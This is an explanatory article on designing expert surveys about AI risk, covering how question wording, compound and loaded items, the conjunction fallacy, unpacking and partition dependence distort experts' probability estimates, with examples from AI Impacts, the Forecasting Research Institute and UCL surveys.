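# Designing expert surveys on AI risk without double-barreled or loaded questions

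## How expert surveys on AI risk work, and how people answer questions

An expert survey on AI risk asks people who build, study or help govern artificial intelligence what harm it may do and how likely that harm is. Most respondents are machine-learning researchers, though some surveys add economists, forecasters and policy specialists. Newspapers and officials tend to quote the results as single figures, but the wording of a question can change its figure considerably. Much of the trouble in these surveys comes from questions that combine several claims or describe the outcome in extreme terms.

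Two well-known figures show how much survey results depend on the question. In 2023, half of the researchers who answered one survey put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or more. In 2024, 3% of the researchers in another survey named existential risk (extinction, or a similar permanent loss) as their greatest worry about AI. The same group of people could produce both results, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about disinformation, which is already here.

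### Who asks the experts

The 2023 figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, counts four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results had not yet been released at that date. Other groups had surveyed experts before AI Impacts did. The journal version of the paper on the 2023 survey (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists nine expert surveys between 2009 and 2019, including AI Impacts' first round.

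For the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, whether they agreed with about 30 contested statements. The survey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), also asked them to guess how many of their colleagues would agree, which is why it is called a metasurvey.

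The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of 339 experts who answer a new set of forecasting questions each month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues chose the panelists to resemble the people policymakers would consult (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth set, which repeated a question from the first set about AI's impact on society by 2040.

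University College London ran the survey that produced the 3% figure. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had written AI preprints. The survey used tick-lists, agree–disagree statements and one open question.

Smaller surveys also get press coverage. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that 272 experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier AI development. That headline figure combines two different preferences.

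Results from expert surveys on AI risk can reach a wide audience. The first AI Impacts paper was, by the group's count, the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) studied surveys of the public, not of experts, and point out that US government documents on AI policy often cite survey results. There is no obvious reason to expect policymakers to check the question wording more closely when a figure comes from experts.

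### Four kinds of item

Survey designers call one question or statement, together with its answer options, an item. Surveys of AI experts rely on four kinds.

An agree–disagree item is a statement that respondents rate on a scale from agreement to disagreement. One statement in the metasurvey was "Currently, the field focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models." Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option. They could also say that the question was ill-posed, say that they had too little information, or decline to answer.

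Respondents answer a probability item with a number. AI Impacts, for example, asks what probability they put on AI causing extinction or something similar. A probability item can also include a severity threshold, the level of harm an outcome must reach to count. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST's survey on AI and national security, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people, and 40% of its respondents saw at least a 5% chance of one by 2050.

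In a concern rating, the respondent reads about a possible development and marks how worrying it is. AI Impacts described eleven scenarios, from deepfakes to engineered viruses, and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues concede that a respondent may rate a scenario as very concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the rating doesn't show which.

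The fourth kind of question is a choice among scenarios. Respondents read several descriptions of the future, often a paragraph each, and either pick the one closest to what they expect or assign a probability to each. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists do this with scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

These question types overlap. Any item that describes a possible future and asks how likely it is, how worrying it is or how close it is to the respondent's own view can be called a scenario item, so AI Impacts' ratings of concern also qualify. The distinction between agree–disagree and item-specific formats is clearer. In an item-specific format, the answer options name the quantity being measured, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". Probability items and ratings of concern are item-specific. With an agree–disagree item, respondents must also convert their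 belief about the world into a degree of agreement with someone else's sentence about it.

### From question to answer in four steps

The usual model of how people answer survey questions has four steps. Its standard form comes from *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski. The steps are easiest to follow with a real question, such as the one in which AI Impacts asks for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

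1. Understand the question. The respondent decides what the words cover. Suppose people live comfortably but machines make every important decision. Is that severe disempowerment?
2. Retrieve what one knows. Arguments, headlines, half-remembered talks and last week's experience with a model come to mind. Nobody searches the whole of memory, so whatever arrives first has an advantage.
3. Form a judgement. The respondent weighs this material and reaches something like "unlikely, but I would not rule it out".
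4. Fit the judgement to the options. "Unlikely, but I would not rule it out" has to become a number. It could be 1%, or 5%, or 10%.

An answer can go wrong at any of these steps, and the finished data set seldom shows which. In one exception, AI Impacts asked respondents what percentage of AI progress would have been lost if only half as much of some input, such as funding or researcher effort, had been available over the past decade. Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%. Grace and colleagues took this as a sign that some respondents had gone wrong at the first step and misunderstood the question.

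At the fourth step, a respondent who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million may feel that the box requires a whole number between 0 and 100. AI Impacts doubts that this inflates its median of 5%, since such a person would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. That seems right for the median, but answers of 0 and 1 are still hard to interpret, because either could stand for one in a million.

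The four-step model describes a conscientious respondent, but many respondents are busy. Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for settling on a good enough option when finding the best one would take too much effort, and Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. A satisficing respondent may go through all four steps carelessly, or skip the middle two and choose an answer that looks reasonable, such as the first on the list, the midpoint or "agree". Krosnick expected more satisficing when the task is hard, when the respondent is less able to do it, and when motivation is low. Experts are able, so the main concerns are task difficulty and low motivation. The AI Impacts questionnaire takes about 15 minutes and covers both the automation of all human work and the end of humanity. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey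 and wrote explanations averaging 92 words. Having to give reasons makes satisficing harder, although respondents can also pick a number first and then write a reason for it.

### The faults of wording

An item is compound if it contains more than one claim, event or condition. A compound item can be clear, as when a form has one box for the number of cats in a household and another for the number of dogs. It becomes double-barreled when the parts could deserve different answers but there is room for only one, as in "Was your bus clean and on time?" A passenger whose bus was spotless and twenty minutes late judges both parts easily but gets stuck at the fourth step, because there is one box for two answers. Another passenger avoids the problem at the first step by reading the question as one about punctuality. Both may tick "no", and so may someone whose bus was filthy and late. The word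 "and" doesn't reliably identify double-barreled questions, since "Do you like gin and tonic?" is about one drink.

A loaded item presupposes something that respondents dispute, or pushes them toward an answer with emotive or extreme terms. "Should the council stop wasting money on the festival?" gives residents who think the money is well spent no way to say so. The presupposition acts at the first step, because respondents have to accept it to answer at all. Emotive words have more of their effect at the second step, where they influence which memories come to mind. Whether an item is loaded also depends on the audience. The festival question is fair if everyone asked considers the festival a waste.

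Besides their emotive effect, extreme terms also raise the threshold for answering yes, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Fewer people will report an "unbearable" headache than a "bad" one, and rightly so, because "unbearable" means more severe. The word's emotive effect may also influence their answers, and a change in the figures doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

A leading question, such as "You enjoyed the meal, didn't you?", signals which answer the asker expects. It puts pressure on the last step of answering, when a guest who disliked the food decides what to report. Expert surveys contain milder cases. University College London asked researchers to what extent they agreed that "it is important that regulators consider how AI impacts different groups". The question mentions only agreement, and few people would want to oppose the statement. Almost everyone agreed,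 but we can learn little from that about how much weight researchers would give to group differences if it meant giving up something else they value.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. For example, a patient might say yes when one nurse asks if the pain is worse in the morning, and yes again when another asks if it is worse in the evening. Politeness explains some of this, but satisficing explains more, since agreeing lets respondents skip recalling relevant information and forming a judgement. Agree–disagree questions encourage acquiescence, while asking for a number avoids it because there is no statement to agree with.

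A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by wording or presentation when the matter asked about is the same. For example, shoppers think better of mince labelled "75% lean" than "25% fat" because the label changes what comes to mind, even though the meat is identical. If two questions ask about different events, a careful respondent should answer them differently, and the difference is not a framing effect. With AI, it is often debatable whether two wordings describe the same event.

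### Wording error and sampling error

Survey results can also be wrong because of who answers. Sampling error arises because researchers ask only some members of a group. Non-response error arises when the people who answer differ from those who do not. Most public argument about expert surveys concerns these two errors, because response rates are low. AI Impacts heard from 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023. Michael and colleagues reached about 5% of their target group, with Americans heavily over-represented. O’Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3% of the 99,516 invitations.

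Errors of wording are a separate problem, and the only one at issue in what follows. A rough formula shows the difference:

reported figure = true average belief + wording bias + selection bias + random noise

Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents. For a share near one half in a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 272 respondents and just under 2 points with 2,778. Bias from a question's wording does not shrink as more people respond. If a third of AI researchers would read a question in an unintended sense, a survey of all of them would still have a third of its answers based on that reading.

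Loaded wording can also cause non-response. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts has fair evidence that such refusals are few, because its invitation did not mention risk and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. This limits the damage to the sample, but Dietterich's objection to the question would stand even if everyone had replied.

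### Why AI risk is a hard case

Most surveys ask about things respondents have experienced, such as their health, their pay, or the party they vote for. No one has experienced the arrival of what AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents therefore have little relevant experience to recall, and many may not have a settled opinion. When AI Impacts asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose the top answer, that this had been a particular interest of theirs. Many of the others probably formed a view during the survey, and people who form a view on the spot rely on whatever information the question gives them. Respondents' expertise is of limited help because it is in AI and, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, not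 in forecasting.

Experts also disagree about the terms. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice (2019)* reports two surveys, of 98 and 86 AI researchers, on how they would define "AI". Terms used to discuss risk can be even less familiar. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, only 21% of the AI experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Most of them would have to guess the meaning of a question that relied on this term.

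Researchers also have no way to check forecasts of human extinction. If they suspect that people misreport their visits to the doctor, they can compare the answers with clinic records. Some AI forecasts can be checked later. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, and in 2030 someone can look up the actual figure. There is no date on which a probability of extinction can be checked this way, and even if the world comes through unharmed, that will not show that a forecast of 5% was wrong.

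O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that surveys shouldn't ask AI researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided the field is. Grace replies that policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that researchers' guesses are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. Even if Grace is right, we still need to know what the respondents were guessing about.

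That question asks about a belief, so researchers have no equivalent of a clinic record to check the answer against. They can still give random halves of a sample different wordings and compare the answers, or interview a few respondents about what they took the words to mean. Some checks rely on logic and need no respondents. For example, the chance that two things both happen cannot be greater than the chance of either one alone, whatever a person believes about AI.

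## What joining several claims in one item does to the answer

A few rules of probability cover the five ways in which survey items usually join claims.

The first two ways to join claims are with "and" and with "or". Suppose an expert puts the chance that AI causes a major blackout in the next ten years at 30%, and the chance that it causes a stock market crash in that time at 20%. The chance of both is between 0 and 20%, because P(A and B) cannot exceed the smaller of P(A) and P(B). The chance of a blackout, a crash, or both is between 30% and 50%, because P(A or B) equals P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The expert's two answers give only these ranges because they don't include how likely the two events are to occur together.

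A causal chain is an "and" whose parts come in order. Say a company builds a system that can attack power grids, someone steals it, and the thief blacks out a country. The probability of the whole chain is a product in which each factor takes the earlier steps as given (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(built, stolen and used) = P(built) × P(stolen | built) × P(used | built and stolen)

With factors of 80%, 25% and 20%, the chain comes to 4%.

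A severity threshold joins several outcomes with an implied "or". For example, "at least 10 million deaths" includes 10 million deaths, a billion deaths and the death of everyone. Raising the threshold removes some of these outcomes and adds none, so the probability cannot rise.

The fifth way is to ask respondents to assume something: "Suppose machines can do every job by 2050. How likely is mass unemployment?" If A is the assumption and B is mass unemployment, the answer should be P(B | A), which equals P(A and B) divided by P(A). It can be higher or lower than P(B). An expert who gives A a 10% chance, and A and B together a 6% chance, should answer 60%. An expert with the same beliefs who reads "suppose" as "and" will answer 6%, and the two will appear to disagree tenfold about unemployment.

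### Four experts, one answer

The invented statement "AI will cause a disaster that kills at least a million people before 2040" joins a cause, a date and a severity. In this example, four experts split it into three judgements, each conditional on the previous ones.

| Expert | AI causes a deadly disaster this century | One comes before 2040 | One of those early disasters kills a million | All three | Answer |
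|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 90% | 90% | 4% | Disagree |
| Ben | 95% | 5% | 85% | 4% | Disagree |
| Chen | 98% | 85% | 5% | 4% | Disagree |
| Dana | 40% | 40% | 25% | 4% | Disagree |

Ana doubts that AI will cause deadly disasters. Ben expects a catastrophe, but not for decades. Chen expects fatal accidents soon, mostly on the scale of a train crash, and Dana is unsure about all of this. They would want different things from a government. Ben would think there is time to prepare, while Chen would want accident investigators in place next year.

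Nobody can infer these beliefs from "disagree." Asking for a percentage wouldn't help, because all four respondents would write 4%, and infinitely many combinations of three probabilities multiply to 4%. A larger sample would only add more people whose three probabilities are unknown.

When an item joins claims with "and", agreement would be more informative than disagreement. If "agree" means a chance above one half, someone who agrees must put every factor in the joint probability above one half, because a product of probabilities is never larger than any of its factors. When the item uses "or", disagreement is more informative. Someone who disagrees must think each part unlikely, while someone who agrees may think a particular part is likely, or only that at least one of them is probably true. This assumes that respondents' beliefs obey the rules of probability.

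Severity is the easiest of the statement's three claims to recover, because it lies on a scale. Researchers can ask for the probability that AI causes at least a given number of deaths before 2040, and repeat the question for several death tolls.

| Deaths caused by AI before 2040 | Eva | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 60% | 5% |
| At least 100,000 | 15% | 5% |
| At least 1 million | 4% | 4% |
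| At least 100 million | 0.5% | 4% |
| At least 1 billion | 0.1% | 3% |

Eva and Farid give the same answer when asked only about the threshold of a million deaths. Their full sets of answers show that Eva expects harm but thinks it will be limited, while Farid thinks AI will probably do little harm but could kill most people if it does any. Subtracting one row from the row above gives the probability that the toll falls between the two thresholds, so Eva puts 45% on a toll between 1,000 and 100,000. Answers like these also make surveys with different thresholds comparable. Eva wasn't asked about 10 million deaths, the threshold in IST's survey, but her answer would have to lie between 0.5% and 4%.

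The curve makes some mistakes easy to spot, because the probability of at least a given number of deaths cannot rise as that number increases. Asking about several dates would handle timing in the same way that asking about several death tolls handles severity. Cause has no such scale, so it needs a separate question.

### Why a more detailed event can seem more likely

Real respondents, including professional forecasters, often break the rules that these invented experts follow. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other judged the probability of both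 a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. The second group's average was more than three times the first's, even though an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could come about.

The conjunction fallacy is judging "A and B" to be more probable than A or B alone. Students at the University of British Columbia made this error when estimating the probability of a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people. On average, they gave 2.2% to such a flood anywhere in North America and 3.1% to one caused by an earthquake in California.

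Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how coherent a story is. People struggle to picture why two superpowers would break off relations until someone mentions an invasion. They also find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause than how likely both are together, and the first figure, which is higher, raises their answer. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65% of 147 students gave a higher estimate for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The students who made this error put the first group at 45% of all men, on average. Other students, who estimated the share of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, said 59%. The students who made the error therefore seem to have started near the conditional figure and adjusted down too little, rather than simply answering the wrong question.

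Only some details have this effect. Tversky and Kahneman found that naming a cause or motive tends to raise the answer when it explains the event well, is fairly likely in itself, and would not otherwise have come to mind. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices 0.36%. The effect was smaller here, perhaps because most people who imagine the fall will think of prices unprompted. A detail that clashes with the rest of the story lowers the answer, as it should. For example, students thought it improbable that a man described as dull was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby.

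Some critics think the experiments reveal misunderstandings more than errors. When respondents see both versions side by side, they may read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", and then the longer version really could be more likely. That can't explain the Istanbul result, because each group saw only one of the statements, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*. Another suggestion is that respondents use "probable" to mean something like "plausible". But Tversky and Kahneman also had students bet on short sequences of die rolls, without using the word. One sequence was the same as a shorter one with an extra roll added at the front, so it could win only if the shorter one did. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer one.

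The mention of Poland may have alerted the second group to a danger that the first group had overlooked, so perhaps 0.47% was a reasonable estimate and 0.14% was too low. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows only that the two averages can't both be right, not which one is wrong. Either way, a survey about AI has the same problem, because respondents can give a higher probability to an outcome with a plausible named cause than to the broader outcome that includes it. It is also less safe to infer from agreement with a joint statement that a respondent finds each part likely, since someone who agrees with "A and B" may say B is unlikely when asked about it separately.

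Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't measure how common the fallacy is in ordinary questionnaires. Small changes to the question did help, though. In the heart attack problem, 65% of students made the error. That share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they gave counts out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

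### Naming the parts of an outcome

Each detail added with "and" narrows the event, but a researcher can add details with "or" without changing it. For example, "AI causes a disaster" and "AI causes a disaster through a cyberattack, an engineered virus or in any other way" describe the same event, so any difference between the answers is a framing effect.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, set out to explain such differences. In their theory people judge descriptions, and two descriptions of one event can get different answers. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability is that description's share of the total:

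judged probability of A rather than B = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Suppose "AI causes a disaster" has a support of 1, and "AI causes no disaster" a support of 9. The judged probability of disaster is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If naming cyberattacks and viruses brings more reasons to mind and doubles the support for disaster, the judged probability rises to 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%. In the theory, naming specific cases like this is called unpacking. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed that unpacking an event raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. The effect was weaker when people judged frequency than when they judged probability.

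In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*. They separated two increases. The first comes from listing the parts inside one question, and the second from asking about each part separately and adding up the answers:

support for the whole ≤ support for the listed parts ≤ sum of the supports for the separate parts

Experts show the effect in their own field. *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies with attorneys, using injury, custody and antitrust cases. Attorneys predict outcomes for a living and eventually learn how each case ended, yet they gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail. The wording also influenced their advice on whether to settle.

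Leaving parts out has the opposite effect. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) reviews a 1978 experiment in which novices and experts judged why a car might fail to start. When the researchers deleted named causes such as a dead battery, all of their probability should have moved to "all other causes". Only some of it did, and the rest went to the causes still on the list. If a survey lists five ways AI could do harm and adds "other", respondents will probably give "other" too low a probability.

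Unpacking doesn't always raise the answer. In one study by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, people judged whether a school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that option made no difference, presumably because everyone had already thought of them. Listing each school as a separate option did raise the total. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that naming untypical examples can lower the answer, because respondents think about the unlikely cases and neglect the ordinary ones.

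The simplest case is also disputed. Support theory implies that the judged chances of an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100% and proposed an extension of the theory. Together, these results make the direction of an unpacking effect hard to predict without a test. Listing familiar dangers inside one question may affect AI researchers' answers less than those of people who have never heard of the dangers. Separate answer boxes for each danger are likely to raise the total in both groups.

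### How the division into options moves the numbers

Giving claims separate answer boxes affects the answer partly because people tend to start by spreading probability evenly over the options they see, then adjust for what they know, usually by too little. With five options, each starts at about 20%. This starting point, 1 divided by the number of options, is called the ignorance prior, and the resulting bias is called partition dependence.

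Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, demonstrated the bias in five studies. Some participants were members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom obtain probabilities from experts professionally. They estimated how likely the society's membership was to fall into each of five ranges five years later. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that half of them saw only one range above 1,000 members, while the other half saw four. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

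Knowledge reduces the bias but does not remove it. Fox and Clemen asked MBA students where two stock indexes would stand at the end of the year. The students knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, and the median probability they gave to a value of 4,000 or below was 25% when one of four options covered that range and 75% when three of the four did. These are the ignorance priors, which give each option equal probability. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the figures were 25% and 50%.

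A simple formula makes the three cases comparable:

reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × ignorance prior

Here w is the weight of the even split, from 0 for a respondent who ignores it to 1 for a respondent who has nothing else to go on. If both halves of a sample hold the same belief, we can calculate w from their two answers. It is 1 for the Jakarta index, 0.5 for the NASDAQ and 0.25 for the decision analysts, whose answers imply an underlying belief of about 9%. The calculation is rough because it treats medians as if they belonged to a single person, but it suggests that the even split made up a quarter of the answer among specialists judging the future of their own society. AI researchers may well know less about the death toll of a future disaster than those specialists knew about their society.

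The wording of a question can suggest how to divide up the possibilities. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked one group of Chicago students for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and their median answer was 30%. Another group gave a median of 15% when asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The first wording brings two possibilities to mind (Sunday is hotter or it isn't), while the second brings seven, one for each day.

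In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of these studies with 603 Americans and a plan fixed in advance. The weather medians were 24% and 15%. The effect also appeared when participants judged a job candidate's chances from part of a recommendation letter, with medians of 70% and 50%. In a question about which company's shares would rise most, the difference was too small to count as support. An earlier effect on choices did not reappear. In 2003, 23% of people took a gamble when its wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested many, but in the repeat the figures were 21% and 24%. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, though with weaker effects than the original. The bias in stated probabilities looks real, but its size evidently varies considerably between questions.

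Splitting an item can also raise the total importance people give it. In a 1988 study that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, business students gave "job security" a weight of 0.30 when judging possible jobs. Other students saw it split into the stability of the firm and their personal security, and the two weights added up to 0.44. Similarly, a survey that splits AI misuse into three entries but leaves accidents as one could make misuse look like the greater worry.

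All this limits the advice to ask about several thresholds, because the researcher has to choose them, and five high ones suggest a different range of plausible outcomes than five low ones. Answers also influence the answers that follow. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases* (2016) reports that the amount of bias depends on the order of the questions and on whether they share a page, and that some of it persists even in a carefully designed questionnaire. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found in two studies that letting respondents give a lower and an upper probability doesn't solve the problem. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* develops a statistical correction from a formula much like the one above. The correction is easier to trust when random halves of the sample have seen different divisions, because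 the data then show the size of the bias.

### When a joined outcome is the right target

A compound item can still be useful when a decision depends on the combined probability of several outcomes. A family deciding whether to insure its house needs the chance that fire or flood destroys it, and doesn't much care which. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing permanent catastrophes from AI may likewise need one combined figure. AI Impacts' item on extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is defensible for this reason.

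Researchers who need the total probability of several outcomes have good reason to ask for it in one item, because separate items don't reliably supply it. If an expert puts extinction at 5% and permanent disempowerment without extinction at 5%, the total is 10%, but only because the second outcome excludes the first. Without that exclusion, the total could be anything from 5% to 10%. Adding separate answers also tends to inflate the total, because people give higher probabilities when each outcome has its own answer box.

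The defence of joining claims in one item seems to hold only if the parts matter to the decision in roughly the same way and whoever reports the figure presents it as the chance of the combined claim. A newspaper that shortens "extinction or disempowerment" to "extinction" presents an upper limit on the chance of extinction as an estimate of it.

Asking only for a total probability also creates a psychological problem, because respondents must think of the routes to the outcome themselves. Tversky and Kahneman note that judging by scenarios makes an outcome that needs several likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. If the danger from AI consists of many small possibilities, experts may underrate it when they see only the total and overrate any single route when they read it as a story.

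### Splitting a risk into too many steps

A survey can split a joined claim into steps, have experts judge each one and multiply the results, but this can also mislead. Yudkowsky has used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of dividing an event into many steps, giving each a modest-looking probability, and arriving at a tiny product.

Partition dependence gives one reason to expect this, although the studies above didn't test chains. Each step is a yes-or-no question with an ignorance prior of 50%. Suppose an expert believes that each of six steps has a 95% chance, given the ones before, so the whole chain has a 74% chance. If the expert gives the 50% prior a weight of only 0.2, they report 86% for each step, and the product falls to 40%. For unlikely steps, the product is too high instead. Two steps at 10% each should give 1%, but with the same weight the expert reports 18%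 for each, and the product is 3.2%. Adding steps can therefore bias a risk estimate up or down, depending on how likely the steps are.

Conditional probabilities are a second source of error. When estimating the fifth step, the expert should imagine a world in which the first four have already happened, and that world may differ greatly from the present one. If a company has built a dangerous system and failed to notice the danger, its safety team is probably weaker than today's average, which makes the next failure more likely. An expert who judges each step in isolation will miss this, and the product of their estimates will be too low.

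According to Tversky and Kahneman, earlier studies had shown that people generally give a joint event a higher probability than the product of the probabilities they give its steps. Part of this gap may arise because a good story makes the joint event seem more likely, and part may come from errors in the estimates for the steps. The gap alone doesn't show which figure is more accurate, so experts who give both should be able to compare them and revise either one.

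Even if a respondent judges the probability of a chain of claims correctly, the answer covers only one route to the disaster. If there are five independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

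## Experiments on double-barreled, agree–disagree and loaded questions

Textbooks have warned against double-barreled items for more than half a century, but few researchers have tested the warning, and their results conflict. There is better evidence that the agree–disagree format distorts answers, and that a loaded word can change the share of respondents who choose an answer by tens of percentage points. Many of these findings come from split-ballot experiments, in which random halves of a sample receive different wordings of one item. Because the halves are random, a difference in their answers larger than sampling error must come from the wording. Most respondents were members of the public, and the questions covered topics ranging from immigration and poverty relief to the respondents' own personalities.

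### Two questions in one

Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, ran two randomised experiments that compared double-barreled questions with versions that kept only one of the two elements. The average answers and the statistical relations among answers differed between versions, which suggests that the versions didn't measure quite the same thing. At least one of the single-element versions had higher validity, meaning that its answers better reflected the intended opinion. Menold concludes that respondents may pick one element and ignore the other.

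That would explain why Menold's respondents answered the double-barreled questions at least as quickly as the single ones. But Bassili and Scott (1996), in *Response Latency as a Signal to Question Problems in Survey Research*, found that people took longer over double-barreled questions than over nearly identical questions without the fault. Perhaps their respondents tried to weigh both elements. Patients did something similar in the interviews behind *Content validity testing of the INTERMED Self‐Assessment*. One item asked whether distance, insurance, language or culture made it hard to get care, and patients who were thinking aloud answered it one part at a time. Response time is an ambiguous signal, though, because people also took longer to answer some questions about how often things happen after Bassili and Scott had repaired them.

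Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2021), in *Capturing richer information*, asked 40 participants, many of them from the University of Nottingham, to answer questions by drawing an ellipse on a line. Participants drew a wider ellipse if they were unsure or if a range of answers applied. They rated four double-barreled statements, such as "I like reading books and watching television", and then each half alone. Joining the halves made the ellipses wider without changing their average position, so an ordinary rating scale would have missed the effect.

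The largest of these tests found no benefit from splitting. Roemer, Rammstedt and Lechner (2022), in *Don't Keep It Too Simple*, analysed the answers of 2,234 adults in the United States and Britain who were randomly assigned either a standard 60-item personality questionnaire or a simplified version. The simplified version cut 29 items from two descriptions to one and put 26 others into plainer language. Reliability, the consistency of the answers, averaged 0.86 for the five original scales and 0.85 for the simplified ones. Scores on both versions were about equally related to life satisfaction, health and income. The original items distinguished better between traits. For example, shortening "Can be cold and uncaring" to "Can be cold" made the item vaguer, because "uncaring" had clarified what kind of coldness was meant. The results were much the same among the 564 respondents with no more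 than a high school diploma, for whom the simplified items were mainly intended.

Smaller studies are inconclusive. *Towards greater validity in Schwartz’s portrait values indicator using experimental research* (2016) describes 113 sociology students in Austria and South Africa who first gave one answer to each pair of statements about a person's values and later answered each statement separately. One method of analysis favoured the split version overall, and another favoured neither. In *On the Relationship Between Item Stem Formulation and Criterion Validity*, Menold and Raykov (2022) compared random groups and found that two-sentence items can change how well a scale relates to an outside measure, which is closer to the textbook view.

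The effect of double-barreled wording on measurement quality is smaller and less consistent than textbooks suggest, but most of these questionnaires join elements that are close in meaning. Roemer and colleagues suggest a continuum from paraphrases to contradictions and place their own items at the paraphrase end. An AI risk item that joins a cause, a date and a death toll is much nearer the other end, where there is little experimental evidence.

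Personality researchers also combine a dozen answers for each trait, so misreading one item has little effect on a respondent's score, whereas surveys of AI researchers usually report each item separately. Reliability is a weak test for double-barreled wording because people who answer only half of every question can still look consistent if they keep choosing the same half.

### Automatic agreement

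Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran the classic American experiments on acquiescence in the 1970s and collected them in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, about 60% of a random group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Krosnick and Presser reviewed ten such studies in 2010 and found that, on average, 52% of people agreed with a statement but only 42% disagreed with its opposite.

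Common explanations for respondents' tendency to agree with statements include politeness, satisficing, and deference to a researcher who seems to believe the statement. Krosnick (1991) argues that satisficing favours agreement because people tend to test a claim by first looking for reasons it might be true, and a hurried respondent stops before looking for reasons against it. AI researchers are unlikely to defer to whoever wrote the questionnaire, but they may well rush through it.

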